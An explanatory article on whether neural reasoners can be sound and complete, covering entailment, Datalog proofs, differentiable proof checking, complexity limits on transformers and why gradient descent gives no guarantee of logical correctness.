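# Soundness and completeness of neural reasoning, and whether differentiable proof checking can enforce logical validity

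## Entailment, proofs and neural networks: the background

A neural reasoner is a system with learned parameters that outputs conclusions, proofs, or verdicts on proofs. Within a stated logic and stated limits, a reasoner is sound if the premises entail everything it accepts, and complete if it eventually accepts everything the premises entail. Symbolic programs that are both sound and complete have existed for decades. Training a network on examples does not guarantee either property, so researchers have tried many ways of building logic into the network or putting logic around it. Differentiable proof checking is an attempt to build it in. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a written proof follows the rules of a fixed formal system. A differentiable version rebuilds the checker from smooth functions, so that gradients can pass through it and push the network towards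 valid steps. Judging whether the rebuilt checker still enforces validity requires some logic and some calculus.

### Interpretations and entailment

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-end Differentiable Proving*, explain theorem proving with a family of three. Slightly shortened, their example fits in three lines:

```
father(abe, homer)
parent(homer, bart)
grandfather(X, Y)  if  father(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y)
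```

Names in small letters are constants (abe) or predicates (father), capital letters are variables, and an expression such as father(abe, homer) is an atom. The last line is a Datalog rule, which is an if-then rule without function symbols. Its body (the part after "if") is a conjunction of atoms, and its head is a single atom. The rule holds for every choice of X, Y and Z. The first two lines are facts, which one can treat as rules with an empty body and no variables. Excluding function symbols keeps the number of variable-free atoms finite. Three constants and three two-place predicates yield exactly 27 such atoms, but adding a function mother_of would allow endless nesting, such as mother_of(abe), mother_of(mother_of(abe)) and so on.

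These symbols have no meaning until an interpretation gives them one. An interpretation fixes a domain of objects, an object in the domain for each constant, and a relation on the domain for each predicate (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*). Every sentence is then either true or false. An interpretation that makes every sentence in a set true is called a model of that set. This sense of "model" is unrelated to the one used in machine learning.

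Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every interpretation in which all the premises are true. In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022), each interpretation M maps a set of sentences to 0 or 1, and L entails L′ if and only if M(L) = 1 implies M(L′) = 1 for all M. An inference is valid when its premises entail its conclusion.

Entailment covers every interpretation, including those that give the predicates something other than their English meanings. For example, father could mean "is taller than" over a domain of trees. Any interpretation that makes the three lines true also makes grandfather(abe, bart) true, so the three lines entail that atom. They do not entail parent(abe, homer). Any speaker of English would add it, since fathers are parents, but no line of the knowledge base connects the two predicates. An interpretation in which father(abe,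 homer), parent(homer, bart) and grandfather(abe, bart) are the only true atoms satisfies all three premises and makes parent(abe, homer) false, and one such counterexample is enough to rule out entailment. A reasoner that accepted parent(abe, homer) from these premises would be making an invalid inference, even though the conclusion is true in the ordinary sense of the words.

The definition is not a workable test for entailment because there are too many interpretations to check. Even if the domain contains only the three people named, 27 atoms allow 2²⁷ interpretations, about 134 million. Ten people give 300 atoms, and the number of interpretations has 91 digits. The definition also covers infinite domains. Logicians therefore use proofs to establish entailment.

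### Derivations, and the search for them

An inference rule is a pattern that permits writing down a new line on the strength of earlier ones. For Datalog one pattern suffices: take a rule, replace its variables consistently by constants, and if every atom of the resulting body already stands on the page, write down the head. A derivation is a sequence of lines, each of them a premise or the product of an inference rule applied to earlier lines, and it is a proof of its last line. Here is one:

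1. father(abe, homer), a premise.
2. parent(homer, bart), a premise.
3. grandfather(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y), a premise.
4. grandfather(abe, bart), from lines 1 to 3 with X = abe, Y = bart, Z = homer.

To check this, a program substitutes the constants into line 3 and compares the result, symbol by symbol, with lines 1, 2 and 4. The check doesn't depend on what "grandfather" means, and the work grows roughly with the length of the proof. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system of this kind, in which a language model proposes facts, rules and derivations. A gate first confirms that a derivation is complete and not circular, then checks the steps in order and rejects the whole derivation at the first step it cannot verify. Entailment is a relation between premises and conclusion, so such a check does not establish that the premises are true. Li and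 colleagues state plainly that a valid derivation from a premise that misrepresents its source leads to a wrong but convincing answer.

Finding a proof is a different task because it requires choosing the steps. One way to avoid choosing is to derive everything. In 1976, van Emden and Kowalski defined an operator, restated in *Sequential decomposition of propositional logic programs* (2023), that takes a set of atoms and returns the heads of all rules whose bodies the set satisfies. Applied to the empty set, the operator returns the two facts. Applied to those, it returns the facts and grandfather(abe, bart). A third application adds nothing. The final set, the operator's least fixed point, contains exactly the atoms that the knowledge base entails. With finitely many constants the process always stops, but on a large knowledge base it may derive millions of unneeded atoms.

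Backward chaining, the method of the programming language Prolog, starts from the question instead. It relies on unification, which looks for a substitution (an assignment of terms to variables) that makes two atoms identical. The atoms father(abe, Z) and father(abe, homer) unify with Z = homer. The atoms father(abe, Z) and parent(homer, bart) do not unify, because their predicates differ and no substitution can change a predicate. Rocktäschel and Riedel describe the search as two functions that call each other. OR takes a goal and tries to unify it with every fact and every rule head; one success is enough. AND takes the body of a rule and must prove all its atoms, carrying the substitution along. For the goal grandfather(abe, bart) the run goes as follows:

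1. OR tries the two facts, and both fail on the predicate. It then tries the rule head grandfather(X, Y), which unifies with X = abe, Y = bart.
2. AND receives the body under that substitution: father(abe, Z) and parent(Z, bart).
3. OR takes father(abe, Z) and unifies it with the first fact, so Z = homer.
4. The remaining subgoal has become parent(homer, bart), which matches the second fact. No subgoals are left.

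The successful branch, read from the bottom up, is the four-line derivation above. The program barely has to search because the knowledge base is so small. If we add a second son, father(abe, herb), step 3 may bind Z to herb, after which parent(herb, bart) fails and the program has to go back and try again. With ten candidates at each of twelve steps, there are 10¹² combinations to consider in the worst case, while a checker given the finished proof looks at twelve steps. A learned guide that picks good candidates can avoid much of this search, which explains much of the interest in networks that reason.

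### Gradient descent and the step function

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers with adjustable constants, called parameters. Its inputs must be numbers, so each symbol gets an embedding, a vector whose entries are also parameters. The vectors for "father" and "parent", for example, typically start out random, and training adjusts them.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Rocktäschel and Riedel, for example, give known facts a target score of 1 and corrupted versions, in which a random constant replaces the right one, a target of 0. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, which measure how fast the loss rises or falls when that parameter changes slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from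 the parameters and repeats, up to millions of times. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, multiplies derivatives along each path from a parameter to the loss, so a single zero on a path makes that path's contribution zero.

Every path through a proof checker contains such a zero, because the checker's verdict is a step function, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, defines step(u) as 1 if u ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and notes that its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Comparisons such as "greater than" and "equal to" are built from step functions and have the same problem.

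For example, suppose a network scores a proof step with a number u, and the checker outputs 1 (accept) when u ≥ 0 and 0 (reject) otherwise. If the step is valid but u is −0.3, the output is 0 and the loss, (1 − output)², is 1, its maximum. The derivative of the loss with respect to u is 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to change u, and gradient descent leaves u at −0.3 indefinitely.

If the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, replaces the step, then at u = −0.3 the output is 0.43 and the derivative of the loss is −0.28. Subtracting the full derivative each time moves u to about −0.02 after one update and to about 0.23 after two, at which point the original hard test would accept. The logistic function here is a relaxation, meaning a continuous function that replaces a discrete logical operation so that one can compute gradients. For equality, the textbook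 gives functions such as exp(−d²/2σ²) in place of the exact test, where d is the difference between the two numbers. This function equals 1 at d = 0 and falls gradually as the numbers move apart. Unification compares predicates and constants for identity, so it too becomes trainable if one compares their embeddings by similarity instead.

Replacing the step with a logistic function has a drawback that better engineering does not remove. An output of 0.43 is neither accept nor reject, so somebody must still turn it into a verdict. Dividing u by a small scale σ brings the function closer to the step, but it also makes the gradient almost vanish away from the threshold. With σ = 0.01, the output at u = −0.3 is within 10⁻¹² of zero, and the derivative of the loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, too small to train with.

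### From threshold networks to proof-writing models

Researchers have wanted to combine logic and neural networks since the first networks were designed. Bader and Hitzler recount in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* that McCulloch and Pitts showed in 1943 that units which fire when their weighted input reaches a threshold can compute "and", "or" and "not", and that networks of these units match the behaviour of finite-state machines. There was then little work on the idea until backpropagation made networks useful in the 1980s.

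In 1994 Hölldobler and Kalinke showed how to translate logic programs without variables into neural networks. *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, by Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, gives the algorithm and proves that, for every such program, one pass through the network computes one application of the consequence operator. The network has an input unit and an output unit for each atom, and a hidden unit for each rule. Each hidden unit receives weight 1 from every unnegated atom in the rule's body and weight −1 from every negated atom, and its threshold is the number of unnegated atoms minus 0.5. It feeds the output unit for the rule's head, whose threshold is 0.5.

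The family knowledge base can be encoded as a network once its variables are replaced with constants. Three variables over three constants give 27 instances of the grandfather rule. The network has 27 input units, 27 output units and 29 hidden units, one for each rule instance and each of the two facts. The hidden unit for Abe, Homer and Bart has threshold 1.5. If father(abe, homer) and parent(homer, bart) are both on, it receives 2 and fires; if only one is on, it receives 1 and does not fire. The hidden units for the facts have threshold −0.5 and always fire. When the outputs are fed back into the inputs and everything starts off, the network switches on the two facts in the first pass and grandfather(abe, bart) in the second. It then stops changing, having computed the least fixed point exactly.

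It also cannot learn, at least by gradient descent, because every unit is a step function. D'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha addressed this in the late 1990s with CILP, a translation of the same general design that uses smooth hidden units, so backpropagation can train the network. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) calls the translation "provably sound", meaning that the network faithfully carries out the program it came from. The proof covers only the weights set by the translation, so it does not extend to the trained network. D'Avila Garcez and Odense write that the encoded knowledge may simply disappear once training on data begins. They add that one would hope training preserves whatever is relevant to the data, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it does.

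Rules with function symbols were harder to handle because they can produce infinitely many atoms, too many for each to have its own unit. In 1999 Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proved that, for a certain class of programs with such rules, some network can approximate the program's consequences to any desired precision. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) notes that the result gave no practical way to build the network for a given program. Bader and Hitzler date the first construction algorithm to 2005.

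That 2017 paper belongs to a second wave, which relaxed the reasoning procedure and learned rules by gradient descent. Rocktäschel and Riedel's neural theorem provers, from the same year, keep the OR and AND of backward chaining but replace exact symbol matching with a soft comparison. A third line of work began in 2020 with GPT-f, which, according to Li and colleagues, showed that a language model can predict useful proof steps. Later systems added retrieval of relevant premises from large libraries of formal mathematics. These models write proofs in a formal language, and an exact checker that works on discrete symbols accepts or rejects them. The checker's verdict is still a step function, but these systems do not need to differentiate it.

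## What soundness and completeness require of a neural reasoner

Soundness and completeness are properties of a system's verdicts, so let N be the function computed by the whole system, including the network, the rounding of its output and anything else that filters that output. Let Γ be a finite set of premises and φ a conclusion, both in some fixed logic, and write Γ ⊨ φ for "Γ entails φ". The system accepts φ from Γ when N(Γ, φ) = 1.

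```
Soundness:     for all Γ and all φ,  if N(Γ, φ) = 1  then  Γ ⊨ φ
Completeness:  for all Γ and all φ,  if Γ ⊨ φ  then  N(Γ, φ) = 1
```

A system that judges conclusions computes N directly. For a system that generates conclusions, N(Γ, φ) = 1 if φ eventually appears in its output. For a system that writes proofs, N(Γ, φ) = 1 if it eventually presents a proof of φ. When N does not accept, it may return 0 or never return a value.

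Language models usually draw each token (a word or part of one) at random from a probability distribution. Softmax, the function that usually produces this distribution, gives every token a probability above zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that the computation up to that distribution is deterministic, while the output varies from run to run unless one fixes the random seed or always takes the most likely token. Soundness allows no exceptions, so a model that samples the word "accept" or "reject" from the full distribution is unsound however well it is trained, because it has some small chance of accepting on any question.

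Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A system that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a system that accepts everything is complete. A system that accepts φ only when φ is one of the premises is also sound, but almost useless. To have both properties, N must accept exactly the entailed conclusions. If N also halts with 0 on all the others, it is a decision procedure, which *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) defines as an algorithm that halts on every input with the correct answer.

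### Properties that resemble soundness

Accuracy is an average over test questions. Suppose every test family consists of two facts, father(a, b) and parent(b, c), plus the grandfather rule. A network has learned to accept grandfather(x, y) whenever x comes first in some father fact and y comes second in some parent fact. It scores 100% on these families because only a and c meet that condition. But if a knowledge base contains father(abe, homer), parent(homer, bart) and a neighbour's fact, father(ned, todd), the network also accepts grandfather(ned, bart), which does not follow from the facts. The network never learned that the child in the father fact must be the same person as the parent in the parent fact.

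In philosophy, an argument is called sound when it is valid and its premises are true. From father(bart, homer) and parent(homer, lisa), the rule yields grandfather(bart, lisa). Bart is not Homer's father, so a philosopher would call this argument valid but unsound. Because the argument is valid, a sound reasoner may accept it, and a complete reasoner must accept it.

A reasoner can also reach an entailed conclusion by a step that doesn't follow. From the original three lines, a language model might write that Abe is Homer's father, hence Homer's parent, and that a male parent of a parent is a grandfather, so Abe is Bart's grandfather. The premises entail the last statement but not parent(abe, homer), as the previous section showed. A claim of soundness therefore has to specify which outputs it covers, because this example makes the system unsound if every written line counts as accepted,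 but not if N accepts only final answers.

The program may also implement its logic incorrectly, and Prolog is the standard example. Given the premise that every X is less than its successor, less(X, succ(X)), Prolog should answer no when asked whether anything is less than itself, less(Y, Y). Unifying the two would require X to equal succ(X), which is impossible for a finite term. Most Prolog systems don't check for this, to save time, and answer yes, even though the premise is true of the natural numbers and the conclusion is false. The running code is therefore unsound, although the inference rule it implements is sound. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to find and fix some bugs in the proof assistant Lean, but worries more that someone will encode the wrong theorem.

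Many neural reasoners have an exact checker C behind them, so the combined system can be sound even when the network is not. Let G be the network that proposes proofs. The combined system accepts φ when G outputs some text π with C(Γ, φ, π) = 1. If C is sound, so is the combined system, even if G generates text at random. Mannucci (2026), in *Ultraconstructive Model Theory via Bounded Adversarial Finite Structures*, proves a small theorem of this sort about a game in which one learned policy fills in a finite structure piece by piece and another attacks it. Both policies choose only among legal moves and a symbolic judge issues every verdict, so bad policies can waste moves but cannot produce a false win. Mannucci states all the soundness results relative to the judge, meaning that they cover only what the judge checks.

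Completeness does depend on G. If the network never proposes the right proof, the combination is sound but incomplete. With unlimited time, completeness is easy to achieve, because a G that prints every possible text in order of length will eventually print every proof. The goal for a network is therefore completeness within a reasonable time.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

Rules learned from data usually have exceptions. As *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) explains, a learning algorithm can at best guarantee that a rule will probably agree with most future examples. Classical logic doesn't define what follows from rules that are only mostly true, so Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") semantics in 2000. Under PAC semantics, a formula is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε in an interpretation drawn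 at random from a distribution D, whereas classical validity requires it to be true in every interpretation.

*Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the definition with the rule that all squirrels are grey. The rule is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of interpretations contain no squirrel of another colour, which is a much stronger condition than 90% of squirrels being grey. Suppose each interpretation describes a park with 50 squirrels, and each squirrel independently has a 2% chance of not being grey. Then 98% of squirrels are grey, but the probability that all 50 in a park are grey is 0.98⁵⁰, about 0.36, so the rule is only 0.36-valid.

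Classical proofs carry over to this setting. Suppose ψ₁, …, ψₖ entail φ, and each ψᵢ is (1 − εᵢ)-valid. Whenever φ is false, at least one premise is also false, so the probability that φ is false is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) concludes that any classically sound derivation remains usable, whatever its inference rules, and that the imperfections of the premises add up. Ten premises that are each 0.99-valid guarantee a conclusion that is at least 0.9-valid, but with a hundred such premises the guaranteed validity drops to zero.

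Valiant's own system, robust logic, combined learning with this kind of deduction. *AI Reasoning Systems* (2018) describes the system's data as scenes, each a list of which relations hold among a handful of objects. A rule states that, for objects meeting some condition, one relation holds exactly when a function f of other relations does. If f comes from a class learnable from examples, such as the linear threshold functions, the rules are learnable too. The system first learns explicit premises, then reasons from them. *PAC Quasi-automatizability of Resolution over Restricted Distributions* (2013) studies an alternative that never writes the premises down. Given a query, this method tests whether there are premises that the examples support and that would prove the query.

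If the examples are complete, one can even skip the proof and count how often the query is true. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that an estimate from m independent examples is off by more than γ with probability at most 2·exp(−2mγ²). Estimating the frequency to within one percentage point with 95% confidence therefore requires about 18,400 examples.

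PAC semantics guarantees little about a single conclusion in a single situation. If φ is 0.9-valid, it may still be false in the family or park at hand, and the guarantee does not apply if that situation did not come from D. But PAC semantics allows background knowledge that entailment does not include. Fathers are parents in every interpretation drawn from real families, so the rule parent(X, Y) if father(X, Y) is perfectly valid with respect to that distribution, and a reasoner that had learned it could correctly add parent(abe, homer). Much of what people want from a reasoner in ordinary life is probably closer to this kind of validity than to entailment.

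In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that uses random bits, and the probability of error is taken over those bits. The soundness error s is an upper bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, and it holds for every false claim and every prover strategy. For example, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised test of whether two polynomials are identical. The test evaluates their difference at a random point, since a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is rarely zero at a random point. Suppose a prover claims that (x + 1)² = x² + 1. The two sides differ by 2x, so if the verifier draws an integer x from 0 to 99, it accepts the false claim only when x = 0. In general, two different polynomials of degree 2 in one variable agree on at most two points, so s = 0.02 for one draw and about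 10⁻¹⁷ for ten independent draws. A true identity passes every time, so the test has perfect completeness.

An interactive verifier therefore accepts any given false claim with probability at most s, even if an adversary chose the claim. A PAC guarantee, by contrast, fails if an adversary can choose the interpretation. However, the probability that an accepted claim is false can be much higher than s. If a neural prover submits a million false claims and no true ones to a verifier with s = 0.001, the verifier may accept about a thousand claims, all of them false.

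### Limits on any reasoner

A generator that prints every text, paired with a sound checker, is sound and complete for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists" with function symbols allowed. It is complete because every entailed first-order conclusion has a finite proof in a suitable formal system, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. If the premises do not entail the conclusion, the generator searches forever. A second search, run in parallel, could look for a finite counterexample, an interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This helps in many cases, but some premises have no finite models. One such set says that nothing is greater than itself, that "greater than" is transitive, and that everything has something greater than it. An unrelated atom q does not follow from these premises, but neither search would ever end, because there is no proof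 and no finite counterexample.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide first-order entailment. One can describe any computer program with a set of first-order premises that entails the sentence "the program halts" exactly when the program does halt, so a decision procedure for entailment would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can. First-order validity is only semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every valid sentence, but no program can also identify every invalid one. A neural network running on a computer is an algorithm, whatever its parameters, so if it answers every first-order entailment question within a fixed time limit, it is unsound or incomplete.

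Finite limits make the problem decidable again, and completeness then holds within those limits. In one of Mannucci's demonstrations, the program checks all 128 ways of completing a two-element structure and finds that none meets the requirements. This result is a certificate only for two elements, and a three-element structure that meets the requirements might still exist.

Propositional logic, which has only true-or-false variables and connectives such as "and" and "not", is decidable because n variables allow only 2ⁿ interpretations, but checking them all can take too long. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most like a power of the input length, and P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an efficient program can check, and coNP is the class in which every no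 answer has one. Propositional validity is in coNP because a single falsifying interpretation shows that a formula is not valid. It is also coNP-complete, meaning that every problem in coNP can be translated into it efficiently. A sound, complete and efficient reasoner for propositional logic therefore exists if and only if P = NP.

That question remains open, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, rank it as the biggest in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that solving 3-SAT (finding values that satisfy a list of clauses with three literals each, a literal being a variable or its negation) takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Chukhin and colleagues report that OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that, for O(n) clauses, runs in time 2^(O(n/√log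 n)), which is faster than exponential but far slower than any polynomial. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it changes nothing in practice. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

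Proof length is a separate difficulty for a network that searches for proofs and relies on a checker to verify them. If some efficiently checkable proof system had a polynomial-length proof for every valid propositional formula, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, every efficiently checkable system has some valid formulas with only very long proofs, and even a network that guessed every step correctly could not write those proofs down in a reasonable time.

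Horn logic is much easier. A Horn clause is a rule with at most one atom in its head, such as a Datalog rule with constants in place of its variables. The consequence operator from the previous section decides entailment for Horn clauses efficiently, but the problem is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in P. This is because Horn rules can encode circuits. An "and" gate g with inputs a and b becomes the rule "g if a and b", and an "or" gate becomes the two rules "g if a" and "g if b". Deciding whether the rules entail the output atom then means evaluating a circuit of any depth, and such circuits can express every efficient computation.

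### One pass through a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has limited depth when it has to answer immediately, because its number of layers is fixed. A longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. In each layer, every position in the input gathers a weighted sum of information from other positions, and then a small network transforms the result. The transformer accepts the input if the probability read from the last position is at least 1/2.

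Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this observation formally in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume log precision, meaning that on an input of n tokens, every number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits. That is enough to identify any position in the input; for a million tokens, this takes 20 bits. Under this assumption, a fixed-depth circuit with a polynomial number of threshold gates, which are similar to the threshold units of 1943, can simulate the transformer. The class of problems that such circuits solve is called TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the result for uniform TC⁰, in which one simple program must produce the circuits for all input lengths. *Transformers in Uniform TC^0* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so using more bits does not remove the limit in practice.

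The impossibility argument for Horn logic is short:

1. Suppose some log-precision transformer, answering in one pass, is sound and complete for Horn logic. It then accepts (Γ, φ) exactly when Γ ⊨ φ.
2. By the theorem, a uniform family of fixed-depth threshold circuits computes the same answers, so Horn entailment is in TC⁰.
3. Every problem in P translates into Horn entailment, and the translations are simple enough for fixed-depth circuits to carry out.
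4. Attaching the translation to the circuit puts every problem in P into TC⁰, so TC⁰ = P.

The conclusion depends on the unproven but very safe assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P. Hardly anyone believes the two are equal, since that would mean every efficient computation, however sequential, fits into a fixed number of parallel stages. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists finding an explicit problem that provably needs more than polynomial size in general TC⁰ as a central open problem, and the known bounds are weak even for depth-three threshold circuits. The same argument shows that a one-pass transformer can't be sound and complete for propositional logic unless TC⁰ = NP.

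The argument does not establish which of the two properties must fail. A transformer that rejects everything is sound and fits in a single layer. The argument also allows completeness up to a fixed number of rounds. A fixed-depth circuit can read the rules from its input and apply the consequence operator once, so a circuit five times as deep can apply it five times and be sound and complete for conclusions that need at most five rounds. For a chain of rules "a₁ if a₀", "a₂ if a₁" and so on up to a₁₀₀, applying the operator round by round takes a hundred rounds after the one that adds a₀.

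Even if each rule has only a single atom in its body, as in that chain, the one-pass model probably still cannot decide entailment. Deciding entailment for such rules amounts to checking whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats the TC⁰ bound as evidence that transformers of bounded depth and polynomial size cannot decide connectivity directly, again under standard assumptions.

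Merrill and Sabharwal note that the theorem is asymptotic, so it applies once inputs are long enough, and a large transformer may still solve all the small cases. The theorem also concerns only exact solutions, so a network that is right on 99.9% of Horn problems does not contradict it, though by the definitions above that network is not both sound and complete.

### What intermediate steps change

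Current language models usually write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and read them back before answering. The threshold network in the previous section also needed its outputs fed back in. A transformer that writes down each atom it derives can use that atom in the next pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed what transformers can compute with t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n. With t tokens, a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine can in turn simulate the transformer in time of about t² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors. With polynomially many tokens, transformers therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Since Horn entailment is in P, some transformer with polynomially many intermediate tokens is sound and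 complete for Horn logic. For directed connectivity, a quadratic number is enough. The construction needs idealised attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, and slightly non-standard masking and normalisation. The upper bounds on what transformers can compute hold with or without those changes.

A short chain of thought adds very little power. For a logarithmic number of tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal could show only that the model stays within L, the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves the tighter bound that such a model stays within TC⁰. The proof uses a circuit that tries every possible chain of thought at once. Ten tokens drawn from two symbols allow only 1,024 transcripts, and in general the number of logarithmic-length transcripts is polynomial in n. For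 each transcript, part of the circuit checks in parallel that every token is the one the model would have written and that the final verdict is "accept". A single "or" gate combines the results, and the construction adds only two layers. The impossibility argument for Horn logic therefore also covers a model with a chain of thought of logarithmic length.

For problems outside P, the number of steps has to grow faster than any polynomial. Pan and colleagues construct a transformer with 7 layers and 5 attention heads that decides every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen number of variables p and clauses c. It writes its guesses, deductions and backtracking steps as tokens, and needs at most p·2^(p+1) of them, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In their tests, most formulas needed no more than 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, which is under 500 for 20 variables. First-order logic needs a chain of thought with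 no length limit, and for some questions the chain will never end.

These results establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Pan and colleagues also trained transformers on the written reasoning that their construction produces. The trained models did well on new kinds of formulas when the number of variables had appeared in training, but they struggled when it had not.

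## Why training by gradient descent gives no guarantee of correctness

The argument that gradient descent cannot guarantee soundness has three premises:

1. Training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples.
2. Gradient descent reaches at best a local minimum of that loss, a point that no small change of the parameters improves.
3. Soundness is a claim about all inputs.

Hence a low training loss does not imply soundness. The premises about finite data and about all inputs are enough to show this, because a network can have zero loss on every training example and still accept an invalid inference that was not among them. Descent may also fail to fit the training examples themselves, by the premise about local minima. Each premise faces a serious objection, and in certain settings researchers have proved that gradient descent does learn an exact procedure.

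### A local minimum with two variables

Logic problems produce local minima very easily. Take the clauses (x or y) with weight 1, and (not x or y) and (x or not y) with weight 2 each. Only x = y = 1 satisfies all three. To get a differentiable loss, let x and y take any value between 0 and 1, and read each value as the probability that the variable is true. If the two variables are independent, (x or y) fails with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), and the expected weight of the violated clauses is

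```
L(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y) + 2x(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y = 1 + x + y − 3xy
```

Multiplying is only one way to turn connectives into arithmetic, and the next section compares it with others.

The derivatives are 1 − 3y with respect to x and 1 − 3x with respect to y. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient and moves any value that leaves the unit square back to its edge. If x and y start out equal, they stay equal, so one number per step describes the whole run:

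```
step              0      1      2      3      4      5      6
from (0.2, 0.2)   0.200  0.160  0.108  0.040  0
from (0.5, 0.5)   0.500  0.550  0.615  0.700  0.809  0.952  1
```

The run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at the solution (1, 1) with loss 0. The run from (0.2, 0.2) ends at (0, 0) with loss 1, where (x or y) is false. Both derivatives equal 1 there, so raising either variable a little increases the loss, and neither variable can go below 0. Descent therefore stays at (0, 0) however long it runs.

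The point (1/3, 1/3) lies between the two endpoints, and both derivatives are zero there. It is a saddle point, because the loss falls in the directions of (0, 0) and (1, 1) and rises in the directions of the other two corners. With very small steps, every start with x + y below 2/3 ends at (0, 0). Those starts make up 2/9 of the square, so a random start fails about 22% of the time, and the chance that ten independent random starts all fail is about three in ten million. If all three weights are instead 1, the loss simplifies to 1 − xy, and descent from any point inside the square reaches the solution.

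Anyone can check the assignment (1, 1) by substituting it into the clauses, without trusting the descent that found it. But a failed search does not show whether a solution exists. If we add a fourth clause, (not x or not y), with weight 1, no assignment satisfies all the clauses. The loss becomes 1 + x + y − 2xy, and descent from (0.2, 0.2) again ends at (0, 0) with loss 1. The endpoint and loss are therefore the same for the solvable and the unsolvable problem.

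This is a particular problem for entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when no interpretation satisfies both the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The three original clauses entail "x and y", and the fourth clause is its negation. A program that searches by descent can therefore refute an entailment by finding a counterexample, but it can never confirm one.

### SAT solvers that follow gradients

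A SAT solver searches for an assignment that satisfies a propositional formula, and some SAT solvers work much like the example. *FourierSAT* (Kyrillidis, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2019) writes true as −1 and false as 1, and turns each clause into a polynomial that equals −1 when the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 when it does not. For m unweighted clauses, the sum F of these polynomials is twice the loss used above, minus m. The paper proves that the formula is satisfiable if and only if the minimum of F over the whole cube is −m.

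They also prove that rounding the remaining fractions at any local minimum in the cube, in either direction, gives a true-or-false assignment with the same value of F. This avoids the loss of guarantee that rounding often causes in relaxed methods. The remaining difficulty is finding a global minimum, which the method does not ensure. Descent can also stall before it reaches any minimum, because these polynomials can have infinitely many saddle points.

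*Massively Parallel Continuous Local Search for Hybrid SAT Solving on GPUs* (2023) introduces a successor that picks a random starting point, descends, takes the sign of each coordinate, and tests whether the resulting assignment satisfies every constraint. If the test fails, the solver restarts, possibly with new weights on the constraints, and after a fixed number of attempts it returns the best assignment found. The latest version, in *Accelerated Fourier SAT* (Christopher and Gretton, 2026), runs many descents at once on graphics processors. It fails numerically on constraints with more than about 50 variables because 64-bit arithmetic is not precise enough. Christopher and Gretton state that their solver cannot prove unsatisfiability, because that would require a certificate that the minimum it found is global. They suggest using it inside a systematic search that fixes some variables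 and leaves the rest to descent.

These solvers don't learn anything, because they use the gradient only to update the assignment and start over with each new formula. NeuroSAT and SATNet, both from 2019, added learned parameters. NeuroSAT is a network that passes messages between the variables and clauses of a formula, trained only on whether each formula is satisfiable. SATNet learns the constraints themselves from solved examples, using a differentiable relaxation of the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

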